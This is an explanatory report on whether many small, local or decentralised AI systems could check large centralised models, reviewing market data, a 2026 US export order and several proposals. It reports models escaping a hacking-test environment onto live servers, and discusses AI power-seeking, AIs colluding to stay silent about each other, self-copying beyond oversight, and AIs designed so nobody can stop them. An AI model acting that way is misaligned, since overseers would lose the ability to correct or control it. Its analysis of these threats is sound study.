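# Can small, local or embodied AI systems check the power of large centralised models?

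## What would it mean for small AI systems to check large ones?

A few companies train the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models and run them in data centres they own or rent. Customers use these models over the internet without ever holding a copy. Some writers and researchers think this arrangement gives too much power to the companies, to governments that can give the companies orders, or eventually to the AI systems themselves. They propose that many smaller AI systems, controlled by many different people and organisations, could limit that power.

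The term "small system" can refer to several kinds of AI. It may mean an ordinary language model running on a laptop or an office server. It may also mean an embodied system, which senses and acts through a machine such as a robot. Some proposals are for lifelike AI, which is modelled on living things and might, for instance, develop among other agents and maintain itself. Others are for bounded systems, which are designed with fixed limits on their purpose, place, resources or lifetime. Decentralised AI is a wider term for any AI that many parties train, run or govern without any one of them controlling all of it.

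A check is anything that lets one party detect, resist, limit or replace another party's use of power. Courts, rival firms and newspapers are all checks. The large actor is the company, government or AI system whose dominance the check should prevent. Checking a large actor is easier than beating it, because a small system that would lose any direct contest can still be useful if it exposes some abuses or makes some threats ineffective.

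The idea resembles an earlier one about personal computers. In the 1960s, computers were large machines from firms such as IBM, and many on the American left saw them as part of the military-industrial complex. A group of Californian hobbyists thought that small, cheap computers would give ordinary people the same power, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. The computer scientist Boaz Barak retells this history in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* and points out that AI has so far moved towards larger machines instead. Models improve as developers add data, electricity and compute (the processing capacity needed to train and run a model), so the data centres keep growing. Barak worries that concentrated power could be the default outcome, though he thinks people and legislators can still choose otherwise.

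### How developers build and serve a large model

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a short program that uses them to turn one text into another. The numbers start out random. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text from a huge collection, and a procedure adjusts each number so that the prediction would have been slightly better. The developer repeats this an enormous number of times, then refines the model for particular tasks and kinds of behaviour, a stage called post-training. Much of the recent effort to improve models has gone into post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific assessment. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* puts the total cost of training a new frontier model, one among the strongest of its day, at billions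 of dollars.

A trained model's weights are a file. Anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model without repeating the training, so it matters who has the file. With a centralised model, one organisation keeps the file and runs the model in its own or rented data centres. Customers send requests there and receive answers, and the provider can record a request, filter it, route it to a different model or refuse to serve the customer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers now layer such safeguards, adding some during training and others at deployment, and continue monitoring afterwards.

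The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so others can download, run and modify it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released one, Kimi K3, which even sceptics rated about level with the best public models of early 2026 (Truth on the Market, *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026). Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel stress in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that nobody can recall published weights and that users can get past the built-in safeguards, for example by fine-tuning (further training). So the developer can't switch the model off for a customer it dislikes, or withdraw it if it is dangerous.

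An open-weight model does not have to run locally. A business can use one on a commercial host's servers, where the host can log, filter and refuse requests much as any other provider can. The model must run on the user's own machine to keep anyone else from seeing the requests or ending the service. This is quite practical for models of modest size. Willison (2026) ran a 27-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen on a laptop in November 2026. But most governments, universities and startups will never have the resources to build a frontier model from scratch, as Just Security notes, and will build on open ones. Users of small systems therefore depend on the few developers that can afford to train a strong model and are willing to give it away.

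### Three dangers

A company might dominate because everyone else's work runs through its models, and it would then decide who may use them and for what. Konwinski describes a small instance, an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade some answers when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski minds the policy itself less than Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to decide, and wants a well-funded open research commons as a counterweight.

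A government might use AI to dominate, either by commanding the companies or by using the models against its own population. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points to China, where the government can veto AI products and control what they tell citizens. It warns that the United States could move in the same direction. If the White House vets models before release, it can keep a company from earning revenue on a model and use that leverage to ask for concessions unrelated to safety.

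The remaining danger is an AI system that seeks power for itself, which many writers call loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier definition of the term as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Barak worries that people would hand control to such a system bit by bit, for economic or military advantage, so it might not have to seize anything. But some of the skills needed to seize power already exist. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and run code on the live servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Truth on the Market reports that the models chained several software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Breaking out during a hacking test is far from seeking power,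 but a system that did seek power could use the same ability.

It matters which danger a proposal addresses, because a remedy for one can worsen another. Government licensing restrains companies but gives the government more power. Releasing weights that nobody can recall reduces a company's power over its customers, but if the model itself were the threat, it would leave copies that nobody could control. A local model that frees a hospital from its supplier does not limit the power of a police force with a better model. Chin and colleagues make the related point that control is always relative to somebody, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost control.

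### Who holds the market in late 2026

The best recent figures on business use come from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a venture capital firm's yearly market survey. The figures cover what businesses pay to call models from their own software through an API. In 2026 Anthropic took 55% of that money, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, for a combined 95%, up from 88% a year earlier. Newcomers mostly failed to win the new money, even though business spending on using AI of all kinds rose from $33 billion to $177 billion over that year.

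Open-source models, Menlo's term for roughly what this field calls open-weight models, accounted for 4% of the spending and 19% of usage, up from 11%. The usage figure is probably the better guide to the question of checks, because spending understates the use of models that cost little or nothing.

The ranking of the three firms deserves some suspicion because Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. The investment firm a16z, which has money in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers at large companies at the start of 2026, and its *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* puts OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending on models. Each investor found the company it had invested in ahead, but both may be right, as the surveys are months apart and count different things. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* reports a third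 measure, from the payments company Ramp, which tracks the share of its mostly American business customers that pay each provider any amount. In April 2026 that was 34.4% for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI.

So the ranking within the top group is unsettled, but its membership is fairly stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* calls the a16z result an oligopoly and reports that 81% of the surveyed companies use three or more families of models. Anthropic's reach among Ramp's customers quadrupled in a year. This competition limits what any one of these companies can do to its customers. It does less to limit power over the group as a whole, such as the US government's ability to give orders to every American developer in it.

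The spending that keeps others out is harder to estimate. Menlo estimates that each dollar spent on training brought in $1.70 of revenue from the use of AI. If that revenue is the same $177 billion, training cost about $104 billion. Konwinski concedes that even a well-resourced commons would not match the largest private budgets. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, which Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen wrote for the Decentralization Research Center in October 2026, is more hopeful. After 36 interviews with people who build or study alternatives, they found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training were still concentrated, but that working alternatives existed everywhere else. The interviewees are mostly sympathetic to the cause, and a system can work without restraining anyone, but the finding helps narrow down where the bottleneck is.

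### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access the company's most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. (Mythos has the same underlying capabilities as Fable but fewer guardrails, and only selected organisations could use it.) The requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no quick way to block only foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone. It described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" by then.

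The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into bypassing their safeguards, and use their hacking skills. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen demonstrated found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the security concern had some basis in fact but describes the legal method as unprecedented. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had consistently advised that remote use of software is not an export. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

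Two weeks after the letter, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies back onto Mythos. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that, as part of the return, Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for pre-release reviews, which it did not publish. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, considers the framework voluntary in name only, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also treats it as licensing in practice.

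One letter from the government to one company was enough to cut off access to the model, because that company alone controlled it. No single company can cut off a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, which makes this 2026 case a concrete argument for open weights. The argument has limits. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that although developers lose control of a model once they publish it, a state can still apply export controls at the right chokepoints. Some US officials had suggested controls on Chinese open models, as Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* recounts.

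### What a check needs

Suppose a landlord with forty flats bills the tenants for shared heating and pads the bill. If the meter is in a locked basement, nobody knows. If somebody sees the meter, the tenants know what they are losing, but they go on paying unless a tribunal can order a refund or they can afford another flat. Even with a tribunal, filing a complaint takes a day off work and would win each household only a small sum, so everyone waits for a neighbour to do it. The one tenant who understands boilers has a reason not to file, because he gets a rent reduction for looking after the building. If somebody files anyway and the landlord can decline to renew that tenant's lease, the complaint ends when the tenant leaves, and the other thirty-nine households learn that complaining could lose them their homes.

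A check on a large actor needs the same four things. The people relying on the check must be able to see what the actor does, have an effective way to respond, be willing to use it, and be able to survive the retaliation. Strength in one doesn't make up for the lack of another, so a tenant who can't risk losing the lease gains nothing from a perfect meter reading.

Chin and colleagues arrive at a similar list from cybernetics and management theory. They define being in control as being able to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. That takes a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with obstacles, and component parts whose own goals are sufficiently aligned. Retaliation is one such obstacle. Their account adds two conditions that are easy to miss in the story of the flats. The tenants have to agree on what they want, since forty households with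 different demands can see and act well and still achieve nothing. They also have to be quick enough. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June order, but the lawsuit had not restored anyone's access by the time Fable came back, within nineteen days of the letter.

With AI, seeing is difficult because customers of a centralised model get only its answers. A customer whose answers had become worse without notice under the policy Konwinski describes would have had little evidence of it unless they had another model to compare. Acting requires a small system that is good enough for the job, and the ability needed may be well below that of frontier models. Willingness depends partly on money, because a firm that earns its living from a provider's model is in the same position as the tenant with the rent reduction.

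Anthropic's experience offers an example of retaliation. Earlier in 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Department of Defense designated it a "supply-chain risk". Bove suggests that the possibility of the government turning off its models at will also created uncertainty about its plans to sell shares to the public. Although investors valued the company at $965 billion, by July it was promising closer cooperation. A volunteer group with a rack of servers would have far fewer resources to withstand such pressure, but it would be harder to find and, if it held its own copy of the weights, its model would be harder to switch off.

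## Who proposes this, and how is each proposal meant to work?

The most detailed proposals come from people with varied backgrounds, including the founder of a virtual world, a science-fiction novelist, Taiwan's first digital minister and a leading neuroscientist. They disagree about a lot, including whether small AI systems should obey people at all. Their proposals also differ in how they would restrain a large actor. Some rely on the small systems having enough combined power to match or overpower the large one. Others rely on rules and institutions, such as licences, audits and courts, which let a weak party restrain a strong one. Others rely on the character of the small systems, which would be motivated to help people. Most proposals combine these approaches, so it helps to ask which one each proposal could not work without.

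### Free agents on volunteers' phones

Philip Rosedale, who created the online world Second Life, starts from the danger of what he calls Golems, AIs that must obey somebody who can also destroy them. They can be any size, from an agent in a company's data centre to OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, running on a small computer at home. The local, obedient assistants that other writers hope for are therefore part of the danger he describes. He expects Golems to run scams, manipulate people and perhaps fight wars for their owners, and he thinks supply chains, money and governments would collapse as Golems fought one another.

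Rosedale's remedy is a population of free AIs, the Angels, which owe nobody any work. Volunteers would install an app that runs while their phones charge at night, much as SETI@home used idle home computers to search radio signals for alien life. The phones would jointly simulate a world whose rules nobody could change after the start. The Angels would run on the same phones, so nobody could edit or stop them either. Rosedale's simplest example is a flat world in which millions of tiny language models move around and chat with others nearby. Several phones would compute each reply, and their outputs would have to match, so that an owner couldn't take over an Angel by hacking a phone. The Angels would grow up among their own kind, learn about humans only gradually, come to pity them and help them defeat the Golems. Rosedale thinks they would be strong enough to do this because he estimates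 that the world's phones and home computers have far more computing power than its data centres.

Several of these steps are doubtful. Rosedale cites the Ethereum blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, as proof that people can start a computation nobody can alter. But in 2016 most of Ethereum's participants agreed to change its record to undo a large theft. Such a system resists any single participant, but participants can still change it if enough of them agree. The tiny language models in his example would presumably have learned from human writing, although he wants the Angels to start without it. He also says the simulation may run slowly, since its inhabitants couldn't tell. They may not notice, but an Angel that needs an hour to form a sentence can't interrupt a scam call. Finally, people can't communicate with the Angels or manipulate them at first, but the Angels are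 later supposed to help people, and any connection that let them help would also let people influence them.

The proposal depends most on the idea that free, intelligent agents tend towards compassion. Rosedale believes this because intelligent beings very often work together when they have the choice, and he considers emergent cooperation a deeper principle than survival of the fittest. Even if he is right about cooperation, compassion for outsiders doesn't follow. Ants cooperate closely within a colony and kill ants from neighbouring colonies. Angels that had raised each other would have good reasons to get along with other Angels, but they would have no shared history with people.

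Researchers who study cooperation among AI systems don't assume that it will happen. Conitzer and Oesterheld, in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, warn that AI systems can interact in unexpected and sometimes disastrous ways, and they propose a research programme in game theory to find out how advanced agents could cooperate. Current models give a small hint of the difficulty. Agarwal (2026), in *Red Button, Blue Button*, looked at how they answer a popular poll in which everyone lives if most people press blue, but otherwise only those who pressed red live. Claude, ChatGPT and Grok each answered in line with their reputations. Agarwal doesn't treat the results as conclusive, and nothing is at stake when a model answers a poll. Still, if models of similar ability answer differently, their training is probably a large part of the reason.

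Rosedale's fallback is that most Angels could be indifferent as long as a small fraction wanted to help. But a small hostile fraction might be enough to do harm. He also expects goodwill from the Angels only while people pose no threat to them, and people's ability to delete the app would itself be a threat.

Rosedale's work on Second Life is a partial test of the method. He told Jim Rutt, in *EP 337 Worldviews*, that he designed it as a world with a few fixed physical rules from which everything else would emerge, and that his team was obsessed with making it impossible to turn off. The users wanted bodies to express themselves with, and the world became much more about human relationships than he had intended. Fixing the rules gave him little control over what emerged, and compassion is one of the things that would have to emerge in the Angels' world.

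### Agents that belong to a group

Emmett Shear, who co-founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, also distrusts obedience. His company, Softmax, works on alignment, which means getting an AI system's goals to fit with somebody else's. Its *Align to flourish* describes "organic alignment", in which individuals who depend on one another take on the health of the whole group as a shared goal, much as liver cells and muscle cells do different jobs but both serve the body. Under hierarchical alignment, the AI obeys a person or a set of rules. Softmax objects that this works only until the person or the rules are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter than the people in charge of it, so control fails when people need it most.

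Softmax trains agents by trial and error in simple game worlds until a small group learns to act as a unit. Under its plan, each successful group then counts as one larger agent, and these larger agents learn to align with each other. The company would repeat the cycle until the agents were complex enough to join groups that include people.

Softmax built a test to measure progress and describes it in *The Alignment League Benchmark*. The test assigns agents to teams at random and scores only the teams, so an agent whose teams keep beating the average must be contributing something. In the first game, Cogs vs Clips, robots on an asteroid gather resources and defend their colony against a rogue swarm. They can communicate only by moving or showing little pictures, such as a heart. Softmax has since retired that software, according to the *cogames* page on PyPI, and now runs online leagues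 in which people and their coding agents compete and cooperate.

A shared score makes the players depend on each other, and organic alignment starts from that dependence. The game therefore can't show whether a very capable agent would keep caring about a group it no longer needed. The analogy with cells has the same weakness. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, and a liver cell has no future outside the liver, whereas an AI that could copy itself to another computer would have a future outside its group. Softmax's central assumption is that AI systems and people will keep needing each other, or that the habit of caring will outlast the need.

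Patrick McKenzie, the host of Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, raised cancer as a case where the analogy with cells fails, since a cancerous cell spreads its own genes at the body's expense. Shear himself used the comparison in an exchange on Twitter, saying that failures of organic alignment would look like cancer and those of hierarchical alignment like coups. He granted that every agent would have to keep aligning itself, with a chance of error at each step, and that the group would need an immune system for the cases that went wrong. By his standard, an AI trying to make itself a singleton, a single decision-maker with no effective rival, would already be cancerous.

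The comparison is useful for thinking about companies and governments as well as rogue AI. Whoever captures the top of a hierarchy also controls everything beneath it, so perfectly obedient models would serve a usurper just as they had served their rightful owner. A cancer starts with one cell, which gives the body time to react, but software can copy itself much faster than a cell can divide, and thirty doublings turn one copy into a billion. Protection therefore depends mainly on the immune system, and Shear's correspondent pointed out that it would give a false sense of security if attacking were much easier than defending. Softmax's mission statement explains how agents might come to share a goal, but not how the group would stop a strong agent that didn't share it.

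Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, also take nature as their model but offer more mathematics. Karl Friston is a neuroscientist at University College London, and all the authors are affiliated with VERSES, an AI company. They expect the most advanced intelligence to come from a network of people, robots, vehicles and small computers. Each agent in the network would hold explicit beliefs about what causes the things it senses, and would adjust them to keep a quantity called free energy low:

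F = D_KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o | s)]

Here o is what the agent observes, s is the hidden state of the world that caused the observation, p(s) is what the agent believed beforehand and q(s) is what it believes now. The first term measures how much the agent changed its beliefs, and the second measures how well the new beliefs explain the observation. Free energy is low when the new beliefs explain the observation well and required little change. The agent also chooses actions this way, favouring those it expects to teach it something or bring about an outcome it prefers. This theory is called active inference.

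Friston and colleagues compare sharing beliefs to identifying an elephant in a dark room. One person could do it by feeling a tail, then some legs, then a trunk. Six people could do it faster by calling out what they feel, provided they all know what a trunk is. The agents would send each other their beliefs in a common format, with a measure of confidence in each belief and its source. On this account, the agents would side with people because people are members of the network and the agents learn to take their perspective.

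Someone can take another person's perspective without wishing them well, though, as a con artist does with his victim. Friston and colleagues recognise this, and say designers must avoid relationships like those of predator and prey, and networks in which everyone ends up thinking alike. They also concede that abuses of power need a counterbalance and that technical means alone won't resolve the harms AI can do in unequal societies. They call for some mix of social policy, regulation and ethical norms. Their design spreads intelligence across many agents, but it doesn't prevent one company from owning the whole network.

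It is also behind schedule. The roadmap, dated January 2024, allowed one year for a stage they equate with artificial general intelligence, two years for agents that take others' perspectives and eight for the full network. The first two deadlines have passed, and the strongest AI systems are still large language models from a few companies.

### Stewards with limits

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green of the University of Oxford want small systems with much less freedom, which they call kami after the Shinto spirits that belong to a place. The kami of a river looks after the river and does not want to rule the forest. An AI would not naturally keep to such a limited role, so they would impose the limits from outside.

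In their flood example, a city sets up a chatbot to help residents apply for emergency money. Its licence restricts it to flood relief for six weeks and requires it to delete personal data after 90 days unless the resident agrees to a transfer. It joins a treaty that commits it and the region's other aid systems to the same data formats and safety alerts. When a housing problem crosses the city's border, the chatbot passes the case to a regional system and records that the local community consented. In the sixth week, it transfers its records to the housing office's permanent system and shuts down.

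The general scheme works the same way. Every kami has a set purpose, an end date and caps on its computing power, data and reach, and it must pause for review if it exceeds a cap. It needs fresh authority and local consent to take on new tasks. Its operators rehearse a handover twice a year so that the community never depends on one system. Several overseers have overlapping powers, which makes it harder for anyone to capture them all. If enough public work ran this way, no single AI would have a large enough role to dominate.

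The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI hosts the project, and its *Civic AI* presents the approach as an addition to existing work on alignment. The approach deals mainly with how multiple systems coexist, and someone else still has to make each system comply with its licence.

The proposal depends on the limits holding. Tang and Green admit that a kami might seek power without leaving its mandate, since extra resources help with almost any task. A flood chatbot, for example, could process claims faster if it had more computers. They say outside infrastructure should verify the caps, with independent audits, so that nobody has to trust the kami's own report. People would then have to trust whoever runs the infrastructure. If a large cloud company enforces the quotas, it can throttle every kami in the region. Critics have also asked whether bounded systems would survive among unbounded ones.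 Tang replies that they would if technology made defence easier than attack, which is the aim of a programme called d/acc.

A simpler problem is that a licence restrains only those who need one. Requiring a licence for every AI that handles housing or welfare would keep a dominant company from quietly expanding from one service into the next, but it would do very little to restrain the government's own security service.

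### Auditors and rivals

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who all belong to a research team at Google, propose in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) that AI systems do the kind of work regulators do. A regulator can restrain a much richer firm because the law lets it demand the firm's records. The researchers think that advances in intelligence have always come from new ways of organising many minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, and that AI will continue the pattern.

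As part of their evidence, they report that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B each work through hard problems by simulating something like an internal argument between several points of view. When the researchers encouraged this, the models became more accurate. The result supports the claim that good reasoning is social, but it has no bearing on the distribution of power, because one company can own the model that produces all the points of view.

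Their institutional proposal bears on it more directly. They don't think the usual way of correcting a model, in which people rate its answers, can work for billions of agents. They compare it to a parent correcting a child. They would instead define roles like those in a courtroom, which functions because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury do, whoever fills those roles. Governments would run AI systems with openly stated values, such as due process, to check the systems of private firms and of other branches of government. Those systems would check the government's in return. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring algorithm to see whether it rejects one group far more often than another. A court's AI might test whether the risk scores that an executive agency uses meet constitutional standards. Without such systems, they say, a financial regulator would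 have to send business graduates with spreadsheets to catch trading systems that collude in ways no human could follow.

This proposal requires less of the small system than any of the others. The auditor must be able to recognise a violation, and a court must act on the finding, but the auditor need not be stronger or kinder than the company's model. The proposal also assumes that the branches of government are willing to restrain each other and can do so quickly enough. The Commerce Department lifted its June 2026 order before the lawsuit against it had any effect. A judicial AI might have assessed the order within an hour, but a judge would still have had to block it, and the department would have had to comply. Someone would also have to build the public auditor, and few governments can train a strong model without the companies they want to audit.

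David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, would reward AIs for policing each other. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI*, Brin (2023) rejects three arrangements that he says almost everyone in the field assumes: AI as the slave of a corporation, AI as a blob that spreads everywhere, and AI merging into one supreme machine. He compares them to feudalism, chaos and despotism. In his reading of history, the only thing that has ever restrained powerful people is competition with other powerful people under rules, in courts, markets, science and elections. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* presents an earlier form of the argument, in which a variety of "mega minds" keep each other honest, and credits the idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec.

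In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, Brin proposes that each powerful AI have a registered name and a "Soul Kernel", a part of itself that stays in one particular piece of hardware, though most of its work could happen elsewhere. The kernel would act like a driving licence, which anyone could ask to see before doing business. People, firms and other AIs would refuse to deal with an AI without one, and Brin thinks such a boycott could spread faster than any law. An AI that exposed a rival's misconduct would earn memory, processing power or other resources. Nobody would have to list the forbidden acts in advance. Brin hopes the AIs would go along with this because separate individuals could become citizens and because none of them would want to live under a tyrant either.

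Brin has kept to the idea since. His book *AIlien Minds* (2026) adds "disputation arenas", formal contests for testing what an AI claims and does. In an interview for Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), he called for a unique digital licence for every agent.

Brin has in mind very capable AIs of roughly equal strength, and any AI below a certain level would need a stronger one to vouch for it. If a clinic ran its own small model, the AI vouching for that model could quite possibly be one of the large systems the clinic wanted to be independent of.

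The scheme needs the rivals to stay roughly equal and to prefer reporting each other to making deals. The rewards work against equality, since the AI that is best at catching others gets more processing power, which makes it better still. The rewards may not prevent deals either. Suppose an AI would get ten units of computing time for reporting a rival, and the rival offers one unit a month for silence. After ten months the AI has gained as much from silence as it would have from reporting, and each further month adds more. Human lawyers expose each other's tricks partly because a judge has authority over both and can punish collusion. Brin declines to design an equivalent court for his AIs. He says he doesn't know whether the idea would work, only that nothing else could.

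### Several powers instead of one

Allison Duettmann, who leads the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on new technologies, makes a more cautious case. She thinks people have neglected the possibility of a multipolar world, with several powerful actors and none able to rule the rest, though she doesn't claim it would be safer or more likely than a world with a single dominant AI. In the most extreme version of the single-AI world, one world authority would control a superintelligent AI and keep the peace by watching everybody. Many people consider that safer because it would stop reckless small actors. Duettmann replies that it also creates a single point of failure, and that hardly anyone has examined its risks as closely.

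Duettmann's institute offers between $3 million and $5 million a year for what she calls technology seeds. One model for them is seL4, the core of an operating system. It gives each component access only to what it needs, so an intruder who breaks into one component doesn't gain access to the others. This separation has been proved mathematically. Duettmann would apply the same principle to AI. For example, specialised research tools could work together without any one of them having broad powers.

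Another proposal is a personal AI that acts as a fiduciary, with a duty to serve its client as a lawyer does. It would look for people whose interests fit its client's, negotiate with their AIs and monitor whether everyone kept the agreement. Two such agents with open code could read each other's programs to see how the other would respond before agreeing. This could help the tenants in the heating dispute, each of whom waited for a neighbour to file the complaint. An AI that could sign up all forty households in an evening, each on condition that the others joined, would make a coalition much easier to form.

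Encryption would help organisations pool resources without giving up control. In principle, a hospital could train a shared model on its own patients' data without seeing the model's inner workings or handing over the data. Duettmann concedes that the method isn't ready for large-scale use.

Duettmann's case assumes that spreading powerful AI does more good than harm. Adding independent systems raises the chance that at least one is trustworthy, but also the chance that at least one is dangerous. If each of twenty systems independently had a 5% chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous system would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on whether the other systems could contain a dangerous one. She herself names the worst case, a technology that would let even a small actor kill everyone.

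### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | The system and where it runs | Why it would side with people | How it would restrain a large actor | What the balance rests on | Assumption it leans on most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosedale: Angels | Free agents in a simulated world on volunteers' phones | Compassion | Helps people overcome AI that serves an owner | Raw power and character | Free, intelligent agents become compassionate |
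| Softmax: organic alignment | Agents that learn in groups, so far in online games | It shares the goal of a group that includes people | An "immune system" stops members that grow at the group's expense | Character | AI systems and people go on needing each other |
| Friston and colleagues: ecosystems of intelligence | Networked agents in devices, robots and sensors | It learns to take people's perspective | No mechanism of its own; leaves this to policy and norms | Character | Mutual understanding leads to cooperation |
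| Tang and Green: kami | Local public-service AI with caps and an end date | Its licence ties it to one community's needs | Leaves no AI with a wide enough role to dominate | Rules and institutions | Outsiders can enforce the limits |
| Evans and colleagues: public auditors | AI in government departments and courts | Its role and stated values require it | Finds violations that the law can punish | Rules and institutions | Branches of government will act against each other |
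| Brin: reciprocal accountability | Powerful AIs, each with a kernel in known hardware | Rewards and the prospect of citizenship | Exposes rivals, and others then refuse to deal with them | Raw power and rules | Rivals stay equal and don't collude |
| Duettmann: multipolar AI | Personal assistants and specialised tools under many owners | A duty to its client | Limits what a break-in can reach and makes coalitions cheap | Raw power and rules | Spreading AI makes containment easier faster than it adds dangers |

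The proposals leave gaps in the four needs of a check (sight, an effective response, the will to use it and survival under retaliation). Evans and colleagues mostly supply sight. Brin concentrates most on the will to act, which he proposes to encourage by rewarding it. Rosedale offers the most on survival, since a large actor can't switch off a system that runs on millions of phones, but he offers little on sight because his Angels don't know in their youth that people exist. Tang and Green's handover drills would help a community keep its services going if a provider cut it off, but their kami have no effective response to a provider outside the treaty.

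Some features of these proposals could be combined. A public auditor could have a kami's caps and end date, and Brin's rewards could go to whoever reported a breach of those limits. The Angels would not fit into this combination. A kami is a Golem by Rosedale's definition, because it follows instructions and its overseers can shut it down. Tang and Green could never license an Angel, because it would have no set purpose, end date or off switch.

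## Can many small systems match the capability of a few large ones?

Rosedale bases his Angels' advantage on an estimate that the world's personal devices can perform perhaps 100 times as many operations per second as all its data centres. He reasons that people get more value from their phones than any company can extract from its customers, so people collectively buy more computing power than companies do. If the estimate were right, a few per cent of phone owners could outcompute every AI company combined. On current figures, however, personal devices can perform fewer operations per second than data centres, even before allowing for practical difficulties.

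### Counting the phones

There were about 4.5 billion smartphones in mid-2025, according to Jarich's *What Does Elon Musk Think About AI on Smartphones?* The best phone chips have a claimed speed of 40 trillion simple operations a second, but very few phones have one. The usual yardstick for data centres is Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its rating in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* works out at about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or fifty times the claimed speed of the best phone chips. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, converts every data-centre chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing peak speeds in this way.

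Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which suggests about 42 million now. For Rosedale's ratio to hold against that capacity, every smartphone in the world would need a chip nearly as fast as an H100. If every phone had the best phone chip on sale, phones would provide 90 million H100-equivalents, about twice the data centres' total.

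The calculation below uses more realistic phones. Only the number of phones comes from a source, and the other inputs are round guesses.

| Step | Assumption | H100-equivalents left |
|---|---|---|
| All smartphones | 4.5 billion, averaging 5 trillion operations a second | 11.3 million |
| Home computers | They double the total | 22.5 million |
| Usable speed | Heat and slow memory cost devices half their speed, relative to data-centre chips | 11.3 million |
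| Hours | Devices are idle and plugged in for 8 hours a day | 3.8 million |
| Memory | Half of the devices can hold a useful model | 1.9 million |
| Repeated work | Three devices compute every reply, so that a hacked one stands out | 0.6 million |

That leaves about 1.5% of the data centres' computing power. It is slightly less than the capacity of the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana and which Epoch AI puts at about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The table is also based on every owner on Earth taking part. If one in a hundred did, they would contribute about 6,000 H100-equivalents.

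Each guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. But even if the final figure were ten times too low, the devices would have only a seventh of the data centres' power. Rosedale could recover some of the loss by repeating only a random sample of the work. The trend doesn't favour his case, though, because smartphone sales were growing at about 1% a year when Jarich wrote. In his economic argument, Rosedale also overlooks that most of a phone's price goes on the screen, camera, radio and battery, while AI companies and their suppliers were on course to spend nearly $1 trillion in 2026 on AI chips and data centres.

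Volunteers could be useful without having more compute than all data centres combined. The five best-resourced AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times the table's estimate for all the world's devices.

Memory limits what the devices can do with their computing power. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes. If each phone could spare 4 gigabytes, the model would have to be split across 125 phones, and the computation for each word of an answer would have to pass through all of them in turn. At a twentieth of a second per hop, that is about six seconds a word. Phones are therefore much better suited to running millions of separate small models, as in Rosedale's example, than one large one.

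### Training one model on many machines

Rosedale concedes that slow connections are a problem for pooled devices but thinks the problem is very solvable. Engineers have already solved much of it for training.

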